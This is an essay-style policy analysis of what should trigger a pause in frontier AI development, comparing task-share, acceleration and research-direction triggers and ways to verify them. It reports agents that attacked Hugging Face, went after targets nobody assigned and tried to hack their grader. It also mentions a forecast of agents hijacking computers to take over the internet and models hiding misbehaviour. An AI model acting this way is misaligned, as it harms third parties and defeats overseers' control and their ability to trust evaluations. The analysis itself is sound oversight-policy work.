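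The benefit of a pause also depends on its timing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because models were too weak to show most of the behaviour that safety researchers needed to study, but he thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. One commenter quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* used to think slowing down was pointless but changed his mind after seeing how much AI agents sped up the best safety researchers he knew.

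Automated engineering could therefore make a pause more useful, as long as safety researchers can keep using the agents. They may still gain less from the agents than other researchers do. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* points out that safety is harder to measure than capability, partly because a model might hide its misbehaviour.

### What the 2026 proposals say about the trigger

Anthropic's June essay says that a credible pause needs a trigger but doesn't propose one. Anthropic thinks we are probably heading for a future in which AI does most of the development while people set research directions and judge the results. It worries about this future more than one in which progress stalls, because there would be far less time to prepare. A company of 100 people might do the work of 10,000 or more, and governments could use that capacity for mass surveillance. Anthropic expects it would slow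 down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but it doesn't say whether reaching this stage would be enough reason to do so.

In July, 1,224 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing "the frontier of automated AI development". They didn't define automated research or say what should trigger a slowdown. Fortune (2026) calls the letter's language careful and slightly vague, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter doesn't call for a stop or a pause.

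thezvi thinks these omissions helped, because people could sign without agreeing that the time to act had come. Dean Ball of OpenAI, for example, signed while saying he didn't know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary. OpenAI itself came closer to naming a condition. In its statement supporting the letter, it said that the acceleration of AI development "may be so high" at some point that the world will need to pace it. That would be a trigger based on acceleration, but OpenAI gave no number.

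Amodei went further in September and wrote that companies must slow down. One of his reasons was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. He proposed that companies in democratic countries coordinate on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". His outline doesn't give a rate, and he says pacing doesn't mean halting training or technical progress.

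In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed five principles for legislation, including "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". These limits would have to apply before AI research is fully automated, perhaps while people still choose the questions. The waiting period Amodei announced at the end of that month meets this condition. But he still considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, so he doesn't support using automated engineering to trigger a complete halt.

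If an individual company can't pass required safety tests, thezvi supports making it pause frontier training until it can. This rule wouldn't require a definition of automated research, because it would apply regardless of how much of the research AI did. But the tests would have to detect dangers from the research process as well as those in the finished model.

### The case for counting engineering

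The most direct argument for pausing at this point is that AI could speed up research dangerously before it can do all of the research itself. METR made this objection to Anthropic's February risk report. If the purpose of a pause is to give safety work time to catch up, it matters little whether a person or an AI chose the experiments that sped up progress.

Opponents of a pause can reply that the measured acceleration at Anthropic is only about twofold, even though Claude writes most of the code. This is a good reason not to assume that automated engineering makes research ten times faster. But Claude doesn't yet carry out whole research projects reliably, and the twofold figure doesn't measure how much a system that did would accelerate research. CSET warns that a large acceleration could happen secretly inside AI companies, with few visible effects until the resulting systems start operating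 outside them.

Another argument is that AI may learn to choose research directions soon after it masters engineering. In one of the AI Futures Project's forecasts, the gap between automated coding and an AI whose research taste matches the best human researcher's was about a year. CSET ranks research tasks from engineering, through conducting experiments and coming up with ideas, to strategy and leadership. It expects little data on the highest-ranked tasks until shortly before full automation. As a partial solution, it suggests tracking how quickly AI moves from one level to the next.

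A measure of how much work AI does could also miss the most important change. Under Amdahl's law, if AI does 95% of the work instantly, research can go at most 20 times as fast. Raising AI's share to 99% raises that limit to 100 times. In practice, compute would probably limit the gain well before that. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* similarly argues that if setting research direction is the last task people do, automating it could greatly accelerate progress but change the metrics only slightly.

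Governments probably couldn't respond within a year unless they had already prepared. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express quotes Amodei acknowledging that passing laws can take time while AI is advancing very quickly. Anthropic notes that verification systems for other technologies took decades to build. Pausing when engineering is automated would at least start this work earlier.

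The weakness of this argument is that nobody knows how long the gap will be. The forecasts rely heavily on guesses about taste, and agents that did all the engineering on two open-ended questions in 2026 still produced papers that human experts rejected. If good judgement takes AI another ten years, a pause that starts with engineering would have to last ten years or end before the danger arrives.

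A rule that requires a pause only at full autonomy is also easy to avoid. Suppose an AI system proposes 200 experiments and recommends 20 of them, and a researcher approves the whole list in ten minutes. The company can truthfully say that a person chose the direction. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* warns that human approval may be perfunctory, and that a company's written permissions may not match practice.

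One proposal is to ask staff, for each important decision, whether AI generated the options and whether they adopted its recommendation without significant changes. Researchers might understate AI's role to protect their reputations. Even honest answers can be ambiguous, because someone who accepts every recommendation may be careless or may be getting very good advice. An auditor could add a few deliberately bad experiments to the AI's suggestions and see whether the researcher rejects them. That would make a full-autonomy rule harder to avoid, but the auditor would need access to the company's daily work.

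### The case against counting engineering

Under a loose definition, AI has already automated engineering, and Clark thinks it may be able to do all of AI engineering. A rule to pause once AI writes most of the code would have applied to Anthropic by May 2026, when the company believed AI was well short of doubling the pace of progress.

Supporters of an engineering trigger can define it more strictly, so that it applies only when AI does the engineering without human review. That rule wouldn't have applied to Anthropic in June, when the company reported that human code review was still a bottleneck. But it would give companies an incentive to keep a few reviewers, however little they contribute, to avoid the rule.

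An engineering trigger might also cover ordinary coding tools, since the same model can debug a training run or a hospital's booking system. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* cites a 2025 survey in which 47% of developers said they used AI tools every day. CSET describes some observers who see the use of AI in research as a mundane extension of earlier software, much like the move from machine code to modern programming languages. Nobody would pause computing because compilers, which translate those languages into machine code, took over much of the work programmers once did by hand.

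A narrower rule could cover only how frontier developers use AI in their own research. A hospital's programmers could keep using a model even if its developer had to stop using it to build the next one. This would solve most of the problem, but inspectors would have to distinguish research from other engineering inside the company. For example, making a model cheaper to run for customers also frees chips for experiments.

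People who oppose pausing when engineering is automated also point out that whoever chooses the research directions can still steer or stop the work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* gives some support for this. Automating routine work could give researchers more time for oversight, and AI agents leave detailed logs that are easier to audit than a person's work. Companies can also monitor agents continuously, which would be unacceptable for human staff.

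But people who give an AI system a task may not control how it carries the task out, and it can cause harm in the process. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Amodei writes that the agents attacked targets they hadn't been asked to attack and tried to hack the system that graded them. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a similarly misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers, though this forecast is speculative.

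*Measuring AI R&D Automation* defines oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. A researcher who can't follow the analysis may not realize that she should stop the work, even if she has the authority to do so.

Competition may also keep a company from stopping even when it sees a reason to. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing consensus among AI developers that progress may soon need to slow, but that any company would lose too much by slowing down alone. A shared trigger for pausing would remove some of that pressure, so a pause rule may still be needed even though people can stop the work themselves.

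The last objection is that a false alarm could make it harder to pause later, when a pause is needed. Politicians who halt an industry and see no danger may refuse the next request. A company that is six months ahead of less careful rivals and pauses unnecessarily for those six months can't pause again without falling behind.

Amodei's proposal already had limited support in September. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed it, but that President Trump rejected a slowdown. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. The proposal didn't involve halting progress, so a complete pause triggered by automated coding would probably face more resistance.

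A late trigger doesn't guarantee support for a pause, because companies and governments may have more to lose by then. Visible incidents may matter more than technical milestones. thezvi considered a general slowdown premature until the Hugging Face attack, which he said should change people's views. If others react the same way, governments may find it hard to start a pause when AI crosses a threshold without a visible incident, whether or not that threshold counts engineering.

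### Three designs for a trigger

A pause among competitors needs a trigger that each of them can check. Anthropic writes that several leading companies in different countries would have to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. The three most obvious designs for a trigger differ in how well outsiders could check them.

| Trigger | How early it warns | How a company could game it | Whether an outsider can check it |
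|---|---|---|---|
| Share of research tasks AI does | Early, perhaps long before any large acceleration | Redefine tasks, or keep a person to approve the AI's work | Only with access to internal records |
| Measured acceleration | Late, because better models appear after the research behind them | Choose favourable benchmarks, or hold back its best models | Partly, using released models |
| Ability to set research directions | Very late if engineering alone is dangerous | Avoid testing for it, or credit people with the AI's choices | Partly, though realistic tests need company data |

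Some measures of automation are easier to audit than a list of tasks. Companies already track how much they spend on compute and staff, so *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes calculating compute's share of R&D spending. That share should rise if AI replaces people, but it could also rise because the company trained a larger model. The number of researchers, in contrast, could hide automation. Until AI can do the whole job, each researcher may become more valuable, so a company could hire more people while automating more of their work.

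To measure acceleration, the same work proposes tracking yearly gains in algorithmic efficiency. This measures progress directly but doesn't show whether AI caused it. It also doesn't show whether the best score is improving, since the compute needed to score 50% could keep falling while the best score stayed at 75%. CSET suggests that companies also report the gap between their best internal models and those they have released, which would make it harder to hide an acceleration by keeping new models private.

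Tests of research direction are the least developed. CSET knew of no benchmarks for ideas or strategy in January 2026, and the tests that researchers have since described cover only parts of the skill. A realistic test would need a company's code, data and records of past experiments. Outsiders can't run the test if the company keeps these private, but models may learn the answers in training if it publishes them.

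CSET considers METR's time horizon, the length of tasks AI can complete as measured by how long they take people, unusually useful for medium-term forecasts. It could give earlier warning than measured acceleration because companies need time to put a new ability to use. But CSET expects a high degree of automation to require AI to complete tasks that take people several months. Anthropic reports that METR had already reached the upper end of what it could measure when Mythos Preview completed tasks of at least 16 hours. Most of the range between 16 hours and several months currently can't be measured reliably.

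All three designs would work better with inspectors inside the companies. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators who have the same kind of ongoing access as employees, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators place in some banks. In his November essay, he writes that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* points out that a company might understate its automation for fear of government intervention. Embedded evaluators could check the company's reports against its logs, and could also test unreleased models.

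Governments could also require companies to report this information confidentially, but CSET warns that a strict legal duty could give company lawyers more control over what staff disclose. Some former officials at CSET's workshop spoke favourably of what companies already share informally. CSET suggests legal protection for employees who report concerns even when nobody has broken the law.

### The execution-only system at two speeds

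The choice of design matters most for an execution-only system. Suppose AI would need three more years of progress at the normal pace to set research directions as well as people do, and that faster progress shortens this time in proportion. AI would reach that point in 24 months if the system made overall progress 1.5 times as fast as normal, or in about 7 months if it made progress 5 times as fast.

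One possible rule triggers a pause when AI does at least 80% of research tasks. A second does so after research has moved at more than twice its normal pace for six months, and a third does so only once AI can set research directions.

| Trigger | At 1.5 times the normal pace | At 5 times the normal pace |
|---|---|---|
| AI does 80% of tasks | At once, 24 months before AI can set directions | At once, about 7 months before AI can set directions |
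| Pace above twice normal for six months | Never, while the pace stays at 1.5 | After six months, about one month before AI can set directions |
| AI can set directions | After 24 months | After about 7 months |

The task-share rule treats progress at 1.5 times the normal pace the same as progress at 5 times. Someone concerned only about speed would consider the pause in the slower case a false alarm. The acceleration rule distinguishes the two cases, but in the faster one it takes effect only after companies have made two and a half years' worth of ordinary progress. The direction rule allows about three years' worth in either case.

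The results change if good judgement is much harder for AI to acquire. If AI needs ten more years at the normal pace to acquire it, an acceleration rule gives 18 months of warning in the fast case, which may be enough time to act. The task-share rule then looks much worse in the slow case, because it starts a pause nearly seven years before AI can set research directions.

Real measurements would be less clear than this. METR's confidence interval for the acceleration at Anthropic, for example, ran from 1.5 to 2.8. A company whose true pace was 1.5 could appear to have passed a threshold of 2, and another could pass it without anyone being sure. A pace of 5 would be much easier to detect but would leave less time to respond. If an international agreement took a year to negotiate, none of the rules would leave enough time in the original fast case unless governments had agreed on the response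 in advance.

Combining task share with acceleration doesn't solve this timing problem. In these examples, a rule that starts a pause when either condition is met behaves like the task-share rule, and one that requires both behaves like the acceleration rule. A combination is more useful when it adds evidence about control, which none of the three designs measures directly. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* gives the example of AI taking a larger part in important decisions while people find more defects in its work. Together, those trends would be a reason for concern at either speed, even if people still formally chose every research question.
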